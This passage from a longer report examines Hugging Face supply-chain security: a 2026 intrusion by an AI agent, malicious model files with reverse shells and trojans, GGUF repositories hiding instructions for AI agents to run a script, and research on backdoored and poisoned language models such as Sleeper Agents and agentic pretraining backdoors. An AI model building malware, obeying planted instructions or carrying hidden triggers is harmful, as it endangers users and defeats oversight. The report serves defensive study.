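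Hugging Face published a more detailed technical report on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), it describes 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and a shared credential that gave full control of a group of servers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company found no unauthorised changes to the software it distributes, and no sign that the agent had written to a database from the servers the company examined. Dubach calls these "bounded findings" because they don't rule out that the agent was able to make such changes.

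There is no public evidence that anyone received an altered model because of the break-in. A user who wants more certainty about a particular file can compare its hash with one recorded before July and stored somewhere else. Most users won't have such a record, but a publisher could supply one, or could have signed the file with a key the hub never held.

Huang (2026), who runs NVIDIA, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on 3 September that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He wrote that more than 200,000 companies use the hub and promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and to competitors' hardware. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face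 deal, Reuters reports*. The deal had not closed by 4 December. NVIDIA still expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

The sale wouldn't change how safe any file on the hub is to open, but NVIDIA would own the company that decides what the labels mean while publishing popular models of its own, including the one with the "caution" label. The outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog provide some independence because visitors can read their results separately. Hugging Face still chooses which scanners to include and how to combine their results.

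## What has gone wrong with malicious model files?

The public cases add up to a couple of hundred malicious repositories on Hugging Face, which now has more than three million repositories in total. Researchers probably uploaded many of the older malicious ones as tests. In 2026 more of the cases have looked like ordinary crime, with fake models that steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. Some of these had thousands of downloads, but there is little public evidence of how many people they harmed.

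### Tests or attacks?

In 2024 the security company JFrog was scanning new models on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports roughly 100 models with harmful code, most of them PyTorch files. One model connected the user's computer to a remote server as soon as the model was loaded, letting whoever ran the server control the computer. This is called a reverse shell, and several of the later cases also involve one.

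It isn't clear who was behind these models. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. A second account published the same code with a different server address and a warning not to download the model. To find out what the publisher wanted, JFrog set up an isolated computer with fake passwords on it and connected it to the server. Nobody sent any commands, and the connection closed after a day.

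JFrog thought the publishers might be researchers, and said that most "malicious" code on the hub came from researchers or people seeking rewards for finding flaws. But researchers usually demonstrate a flaw with something harmless, such as opening the calculator, while these models could have given a stranger control of a real computer.

Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account after several reports from users that it was dangerous. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these users were victims, though they may have noticed the code without running it. JFrog didn't publish download counts.

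A larger search in the same year covered most of the hub. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a scanning program that ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes. MalHug extracted code from pickle files, Keras models and scripts included with some datasets, and picked out calls to risky functions. It then traced how data moved through the code. For example, a script that looks up the user's name may be harmless, but one that also sends the name to an outside server could be stealing information. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

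In the first step, the researchers found 4,639 uses of risky functions. About 91% were `getattr`, the function that makes PickleScan flag harmless YOLO models, and they found no malicious use of it. They eventually identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Publishers had uploaded these between March 2022 and June 2024, so the three months are how long the search had been running.

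Some of the 91 models were proofs of concept, harmless demonstrations that an attack is possible. Others opened reverse shells. The other finds included a repository with code that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and a dataset script that sent details of the user's computer to an outside server. Ten of the models came from the second account in JFrog's report, so the two counts overlap. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how many people had downloaded the models or whether anyone was harmed.

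On 20 January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two more models that opened reverse shells and that PickleScan had failed to flag. ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new attack method, partly because they didn't imitate any popular model. PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open them, so few people are likely to have run one by accident.

Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and improved PickleScan. But Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots that they had been online for more than eight months. Nobody published a download count or identified a victim.

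Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes a more serious attempt. One account had uploaded several PyTorch files that downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The trojan came from a toolkit used by both security testers and criminals. Three of the files were under 2 kilobytes each, far too small to contain a useful model. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them when Rapid7 looked, but such warnings don't block downloads. Rapid7 gave no figures for downloads or victims.

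### Fake models in 2026

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a repository to Hugging Face under the guise of a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. A real model of that kind would be about 300 megabytes, but this file was 10 kilobytes and contained only a reverse shell. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it was downloaded 108 times in three days. None of the site's scanners had flagged it, although some hadn't finished. Hugging Face removed the repository after the researchers reported it. The account's name included the word "Testing", so this may have been another experiment.

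The next case was clearly an attack. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A stranger copied its description almost word for word into a new repository and added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private files. Users who followed the instructions started the script themselves, so the attack didn't depend on any flaw in how programs load models.

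HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The attacker had therefore probably faked the popularity that some users treat as a sign of community trust.

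HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

Criminals also use the hub simply to store files. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports findings from the security company Acronis, including an attack on Vietnamese financial organisations that fetched a malicious program from a Hugging Face dataset repository. Satou's (2026) *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept stolen data in private datasets on the hub. Victims of these attacks didn't have to download or load a model, so the attacks don't belong in a count of malicious models.

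The clearest evidence of harm comes from a campaign that began in September. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker was after servers with graphics processors, according to a Russian news report on the findings, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). If the owner allowed remote code, the malicious program started before any weights loaded. It used the server to mine cryptocurrency, and some versions also opened a reverse shell.

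The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular, which contained no model, had 28,412 by 28 October. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

The hub's scanners missed the malicious Python code. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked the most popular of these, but a copy under a different account was still available when Antipov wrote about it on 31 October. An attacker can create a new account with almost no effort, so removing one may only cause a short delay.

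ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that JFrog reported on 24 November. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it and saved them to a repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and so published its own keys. The person directing the agent remains unidentified.

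The same account published a second fake model five hours later, and the hub showed no warning for it. Most of the account's other repositories were experiments with broken files. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone else in the places where the models would have saved it. This is better evidence that no one else ran the code than a lack of complaints would be, although the code could have run on a machine that blocked it from sending anything.

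Two days later, on 26 November, Düzgün scanned the hub for a project called Malspark and found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts. All five offered "uncensored" models. Two contained a trojan that could steal passwords, record what the user typed and mine cryptocurrency. The publisher had changed the chat template so that the model's answers included a command, and the trojan started only if the user ran that command, not when the model loaded. The other three repositories had hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't obtain a copy of the script, so what it did is unknown.

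The two repositories with the trojan had 1,488 and 458 downloads by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The other three had 482 between them, for a total of 2,428.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article, followed up on 29 November. By then Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick confirmed from the hash that it was the same file. The article also reports that the two files with the trojan were uploaded on 22 and 24 November and that the publisher added the command only on 26 November, so anyone who checked the model's answers on the first day would have found nothing wrong with them.

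A user can spot some of these fakes by checking the file size, since several contained no weights or far too few. This check wouldn't have helped with the files containing the trojan, which were working models.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

The best-known case of tampering with models happened at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and did not involve a hub. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports the company's statement, which also said that the incident had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

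Posts on Chinese social media had described a much bigger incident, with training disrupted on more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these accounts exaggerated. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) still put the damage at $10 million in its headline.

The following month, ByteDance sued the former intern. TechNode (2024) reports that the company alleged the intern had tampered in June and July because of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. The company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to Mo and Goh (2024), an internal memo quoted in the Chinese press accused the intern of manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. These are one side's allegations, and the intern didn't immediately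 respond to the reporters' questions.

PyTorch's developers cited the incident as an attack with tampered checkpoints when they changed their default, but the company's public statement, as Chen reports it, doesn't mention checkpoints. Either way, the saboteur had legitimate access, so neither a scanner on a public hub nor a rule against downloading models from strangers could have prevented the attack. The incident is not evidence of how common malicious uploads are.

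### How common are malicious files?

The published counts differ enormously, mainly because they count different things.

| Search | Examined | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's scans, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | 1 in 27 |
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 malicious models, including tests | 1 in 7,800 |
| Malspark, GGUF repositories only | 226,310 repositories | 5 malicious repositories | 1 in 45,000 |
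| Malspark, all repositories | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious repositories | 1 in 650,000 |

Protect AI's figure counts scanner warnings, while MalHug and Malspark tried to count only malicious files.

The rate in the last row, about 1.5 per million, makes the hub look safer than the evidence supports. All five files that Düzgün found were GGUF files, and the tool released with the results checks GGUF files. A search of this kind provides little evidence about pickle files or remote code in the other three million repositories. The number of GGUF repositories, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, is therefore a fairer denominator for the rate.

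MalHug's rate is about six times higher than Malspark's for GGUF repositories, but this doesn't mean the hub has become safer. MalHug searched mainly pickle and Keras files, which can run code during loading and so attract both attackers and researchers. Its total also includes proofs of concept. About 133,000 of the model repositories it covered were empty, and leaving those out raises its rate to about 1 in 6,300.

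Malspark also counted only what was online on one day, so it missed models that had already been removed or not yet been uploaded. If attackers uploaded one malicious model each day and the hub removed each after 24 hours, a scan on any given day would find only one of the year's 365. The two repositories with the trojan were less than a week old when Düzgün found them, so a scan a week earlier would have missed both.

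A few people can also change the rate greatly. Two accounts were behind all five of Malspark's finds, and Pluto Security attributes the 31 repositories it reported to a single campaign. If those 31 had contained GGUF files and still been online in late November, Malspark's rate would have been about seven times as high.

Each search also had blind spots:

- JFrog concentrated on PyTorch and TensorFlow files, the types most likely to run code during loading.
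- MalHug couldn't examine restricted repositories, and its list of risky functions may have been incomplete. It treated GGUF as a safe format and, for models, didn't analyse the separate Python files that the attacker used in the Qwen2 campaign.
- Malspark could find a harmful chat template or extra data in a GGUF file, but a trained backdoor would look like any other set of weights.

Attackers' mistakes helped expose some of the attacks. Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account, and the AI agent was discovered because it had published its own keys. More careful attackers are probably harder to find, so the record may make attackers look clumsier than they are. It also leaves out attacks on private repositories, which companies might discover but not announce.

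These counts are lower limits, but they help check the earlier false-alarm calculation, which assumed that 1 repository in 50,000 is malicious. That is close to Malspark's rate for GGUF files. At MalHug's rate, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless repositories would raise about 78 false alarms for each malicious repository, instead of 500.

### Why downloads are not victims

Malspark's headline refers to "2400+ victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many downloads are automated, and a security company that checks every new model adds to the download count of every malicious one.

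Even a real person who downloads a malicious model may come to no harm. For the trojan to infect someone's computer, the person had to:

1. have a version of the file that included the command, which the publisher added on 26 November
2. run the model on a Windows computer
3. get an answer in which the model repeated the command
4. run that command, without an antivirus program or anything else stopping it.

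KIberblick says the number of infections is unknown. A rough estimate is about 10 computers, assuming that 1,000 of the 1,946 downloads of those two models were by people who meant to use them, 30% of those people had the later version, 70% of that group used Windows, and 5% of those Windows users ran the command. These percentages are guesses, and the real number could be zero or over a hundred.

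The Qwen2 campaign is the only one of these cases with figures for both downloads and affected machines. Pluto Security saw nine machines mining, compared with more than 32,000 downloads, but it couldn't see every infected machine, so these figures don't give an infection rate. The attacker's income of $5,000 also suggests a small operation, since it would be only about 16 cents per server if every download had infected one.

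Victims may have lost more than the attacker gained. A company with a reverse shell on one of its servers has to replace every password and key stored there and may need to rebuild the machine. This work could easily cost more than $5,000.

A malicious model can also have more victims than downloads, because a company might download it once and copy it to 50 servers. Düzgün, however, writes that the number of affected users is at most the number of downloads. The count of 2,428 excludes downloads of the copy on Ollama.

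In most cases, we don't know whether anyone was harmed. Someone whose passwords are stolen may never connect the theft to a model they tried a month earlier, and a company that does make the connection may prefer not to publish it. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

### The average risk and the worst case

The risk from a randomly chosen repository appears to be very small. If a malicious file would cost a company $50,000, its expected loss per repository would be about $1 at Malspark's rate for GGUF files and about $6 at MalHug's. If the searches missed nine out of ten malicious files, the expected losses would rise to about $11 and $64, still less than the $100 cost of the hour-long check in the earlier example.

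Most downloads are probably safer than this, because they come from a small number of popular repositories. Kellas and colleagues counted more than 2.1 billion downloads a month in early 2025 from popular repositories with pickle files. At that rate, the 32,000 downloads in the Qwen2 campaign would be fewer than 1 in 100,000 over two months.

The risk is higher for models advertised as uncensored. All five malicious models Malspark found were advertised this way, and Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July. If there were roughly as many in November, about 1 in 1,300 was malicious, which is 35 times the rate for GGUF repositories in general. The comparison is rough because publishers don't tag models consistently and five is a small number. But it makes sense that attackers would choose this category, because the original developers rarely publish uncensored versions,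 so users expect to get them from strangers.

None of these cases involved malicious code in a well-known publisher's own repository. The fake Privacy Filter came from an account unconnected to OpenAI, and the fake Qwen2 models had nothing to do with Alibaba. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder in its July break-in had altered any public models. So the record supports trusting official repositories more than unknown accounts, provided the user checks which account a file comes from.

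The lack of a recorded attack through a popular repository does not show that one is very unlikely. The earliest malicious file in the MalHug study dates from March 2022, so the record covers a little over four and a half years. When an event has not happened in *n* years, statisticians use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit for its yearly rate, with 95% confidence. Here the limit is about 0.6 attacks a year. Even if every such attack had become public, the record would be consistent with rates as different as one attack a century and one every year and a half or so.

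Such an attack could also be far larger than any known one. The sentence model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, or about 7 million times a day. If an attacker took over its repository for one day and 1 download in 1,000 led to an infected machine, about 7,000 machines would be infected. The real number would depend on the file's format, the settings of the software that loaded it, and how many programs were set to download an exact version.

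If an attack like that happened only once in ten years, it would still infect an average of 700 machines a year, far more than the nine seen in the Qwen2 campaign. Most of the total risk may therefore come from a kind of attack that has not yet happened. Avoiding suspicious accounts would not reduce that risk, because the malicious file would come from an account that people have good reason to trust.

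## What can a model carry even when its file is safe to open?

A model can behave harmfully even if its file contains only numbers, because those numbers determine what it does. Researchers have repeatedly built models that act normally until the input contains a particular word, image or situation, called a trigger. Some of these backdoors survived further training. There is no well-documented public case of a deliberately backdoored set of weights harming its users, but such a case would be hard to notice. Honest mistakes are better documented, and some have affected releases from large companies.

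### How a list of numbers can hold a backdoor

A very simple spam filter might give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and block the message if the total is above zero. "Winner" might have a weight of 3 and "meeting" a weight of −2. If the publisher gives one rare word a weight of −100, almost any message containing that word gets through. The file is still just a list of labels and numbers, so it is safe to open and contains no malware for a scanner to find. Tests on ordinary messages show normal accuracy because they don't contain the word.

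Someone who read through this filter's weights might notice the −100, but a language model has billions of weights, and a backdoor can be spread across many of them. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of research on open models, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model's weights, unlike a program's source code, have no clear link to its behaviour that a person could read off. However, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering triggers, though not all of them, from the weights of small fine-tuned models.

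The same paper has a simple example of a backdoor. A small model learns to name capital cities and to ignore any wrong guess in the question. A backdoored version does this too, unless the question begins with a secret phrase, in which case it agrees with the guess. Two numbers describe such a model:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Here it is close to 100%.
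- **Clean accuracy:** the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. Here it is about 88%, the same as without the backdoor.

### Early experiments with reused models

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to recognise American traffic signs, but to classify stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs. This backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%, so a customer who judged the network by its test results would have accepted it. The researchers then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as someone might do with a downloaded model. The backdoor partly survived, and accuracy was 25% lower on average when the sticker was in the picture.

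*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes a similar experiment with BERT, a Google language model that many people were downloading and fine-tuning at the time. The researchers tampered with BERT's weights, fine-tuned it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and then inserted trigger words into negative reviews. A model built on the original weights classified 4.2% of these reviews as positive. Models tampered with using the methods designed to survive fine-tuning classified 99.8% to 100% of them as positive. The tampered models' accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 92.2% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for the untampered model.

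The attacker in this experiment didn't need to know exactly what the user would do. The attack worked almost as well when the researchers prepared the weights with reviews from a different website. A simpler method was less reliable in that situation. In one case it changed only 14.5% of the reviews and reduced ordinary accuracy to 83.1%, a drop the user would probably have noticed.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

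Companies that release chatbots put them through much more training than Kurita and colleagues did, including training meant to stop harmful behaviour. *Sleeper Agents*, published by researchers at Anthropic in January 2024, tested whether such training removes a backdoor. One of their models answered normally unless a certain tag appeared in the prompt, in which case it repeated a hostile sentence. The backdoor survived three kinds of training: fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding good answers, and penalising bad behaviour on prompts the researchers had found to cause it.

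Later attempts to repeat this gave mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication with five backdoored versions of Meta's Llama models, which differed in size, training examples and the procedure that adjusted their weights. The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning the model on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate training changes how the model responds to almost everything.

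| Backdoored model | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first version | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, second version | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B, third version | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B, first version | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, second version | Survived | Survived |

The pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor also faded early and returned as the same training continued. A company that tested its model in between could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

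The researchers also tried three backdoored models made by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed those backdoors with little damage. They concluded that making a backdoor that survives training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. But their training was more aggressive than is normal for models of this size, and it made some of the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The lease firm would have no reason to train its model that aggressively, so its fine-tuning would be less likely to remove a backdoor.

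### How much bad data does it take?

In these experiments, the attacker controlled the model's training or its weights. An attacker can also put documents on the public web and wait for an honest developer to collect them as training data. The developer would then publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after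 a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered most. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

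A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but it isn't very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

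### From poisoned web pages to a finished agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor through a full sequence of training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was malicious, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

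They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text that would already be on the target's computer. The table shows how often the finished agent carried out the attack at least once in 32 tries, with 0.1% malicious data and the more effective of the two kinds of malicious document.

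| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 tries as one makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If every prompt were equally likely to set off the attack, 92.7% over 32 tries would mean about 8% per try, and 10.5% would mean about 0.3%. The true averages could be higher, because some prompts probably worked much more often than others. A rate of 8% might be enough for an attacker, since an agent that works all day may meet the trigger many times and the attack has to succeed only once.

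Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The 4-billion-weight models trained with malicious data averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored agents attempted the attack in at most 0.06% of samples.

The main experiment used 100 million tokens of malicious text (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues used. The largest model still carried out some attacks when the share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. The attack became more effective as the models grew, but even the largest had only 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues.

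This weakens the case for trusting a downloaded model because of its publisher's reputation. A well-known company has good reasons not to plant a backdoor, but it may still collect a stranger's web pages as training data. Its data filters might remove those pages, though Hu and colleagues designed their documents to look like ordinary technical writing.

### What happens when the next person fine-tunes the model?

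Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied how later training affects a backdoor already in an agent. In each of 115 experiments, they started with a backdoored version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and trained in a second backdoor, one the defender knew about, to see whether it would displace the first.

Adding a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, while 15 survived completely. In other cases the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's behaviour. The researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, which removed almost all of the remaining original backdoors. If an attacker had installed several backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

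This was a deliberate attempt to remove backdoors, so the results don't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning would remove them by accident. They suggest that the outcome is hard for an outsider to predict. A user of the lease model can't assume that the firm's training removed any backdoor from the base model, especially if the firm trained an adapter, which leaves all the original weights unchanged.

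### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's writing, even when the writing has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
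2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the rest. The student is usually a copy of the same base model, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

In some cases, the student outputs "cat" much more often than before. This matters because developers often train models on text generated by other models, and they could read every line of it and find nothing wrong.

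Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they had different ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. They also gave a mathematical reason. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher's output tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, which can pass on unrelated traits.

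Other researchers have found more conditions under which subliminal learning fails. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect appeared when they trained an adapter of a suitable size but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In one test, a student model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt out of the test. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

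However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on number lists, along with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical increase among those students. All but the last row are for Pythia, a family of small research models.

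| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a model with the teacher made the transfer far stronger and more reliable in this experiment, but some transfer happened without it. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues' explanation. Most of their models had only 160 million weights, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after so much training that the students got worse at ordinary language.

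Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. Their teacher model answered in French if a prompt contained a certain kind of name. The student model trained on number lists that contained no names or French, and then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such a name and on no other prompts. In this version of the experiment, the student also learned from the probabilities that the teacher had assigned to other possible continuations, which someone who only has the teacher's text can't see. A student trained only on the numbers also acquired some of the backdoor, but it needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

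The conditions that favour subliminal learning are common on hubs. Most Qwen derivatives are adapters, for example, and many share a base model. If the lease firm used another Qwen derivative to write some of its training examples, the firm's model could pick up that derivative's traits along with its knowledge of leases. The firm might not mention in its model description where the examples came from.

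### Honest mistakes

A model can also be damaged by accident. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, and volunteers quickly converted it to GGUF for llama.cpp. Before a language model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The llama.cpp tokenizer split some text, including long numbers, differently from Meta's. Users noticed the converted models making strange mistakes in simple addition. The developers fixed the problem 11 days after Llama 3 came out, but people who had already downloaded a conversion needed a new file. The old files opened normally and mostly gave sensible answers.

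In January 2025, Microsoft published its Phi-4 model on Hugging Face with errors in the tokenizer settings and the chat template. The developers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, found them within days while preparing their own version, and Microsoft adopted the corrections. This depended on specialists closely examining a popular model. If the lease model had the same errors, its users might never find them, because they would just think the model was mediocre.

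It can also be hard to tell whether a mistake claimed by a model's publisher really happened. On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer of the startup HyperWrite announced Reflection 70B and presented it as the best open model in the world. Within days, people who tested the published weights got much lower scores than Shumer had reported. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and published new files, but independent testers still couldn't reproduce the results. About a month after the announcement, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied training data, published a review that attributed some of the original scores to an error in the testing code. People still dispute whether the first upload was damaged.

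People noticed these faults because they affected ordinary use or contradicted a published score. A backdoor does neither if it works as intended.

### Has a backdoored model harmed anyone?

The best-known backdoor-like model on a public hub was a demonstration. In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited EleutherAI's open model GPT-J to give a false answer about who first walked on the moon. The company named the edited model PoisonGPT and uploaded it under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI's. Its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril Security explained what it had done, and Hugging Face disabled the model. Comparing the file's hash with the original's would have exposed the change, but Zingg and colleagues point out that many users don't know how to do this or don't do it routinely.

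Other backdoored models are on Hugging Face today, including some that researchers published after replicating *Sleeper Agents*, with "sleeper agent" in the names. No public report shows that anyone has used backdoored weights to harm the people who downloaded them. The closest case is the set of GGUF files that Düzgün found in November 2026, but their publisher had hidden the instructions in the chat template, which a person can read, rather than in the weights.

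The lack of known cases is more reassuring if attacks are likely to become public. Suppose there had been ten such attacks. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that we would know of none is about 0.1%, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against ten attacks. If each had only a 5% chance, we would know of none about 60% of the time, so the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence.

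The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can centrally monitor how people use open models, and that the models' effects are hard to trace. A server that starts mining cryptocurrency attracts attention, but a wrong answer caused by a backdoor looks like any other wrong answer from a language model. Anyone who became suspicious would still have to show that the behaviour was deliberate, and it might have come from poisoned web pages that the publisher had collected in good faith. A model may also contain a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

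There are other reasons to think these attacks are rare. Someone who wants passwords can upload a fake model with a malicious script, which takes less skill than planting a backdoor and works immediately. Zingg and colleagues add that it is hard to predict exactly how tampering will change a model's behaviour, which makes a backdoor less dependable. These reasons apply mostly to criminals looking for quick money, and less to someone with plenty of time and a particular company in mind, who may need the trigger to work only once.

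## What do laboratories and companies check before building on someone else's model?

Developers who build on another company's model usually publish tests of its capabilities, but much less about whether it might contain a backdoor or be vulnerable to attack. They may have run security tests in private, but customers are left with little evidence. Government institutes have published some such security tests, mostly of Chinese models.

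### What developers disclosed about the base model

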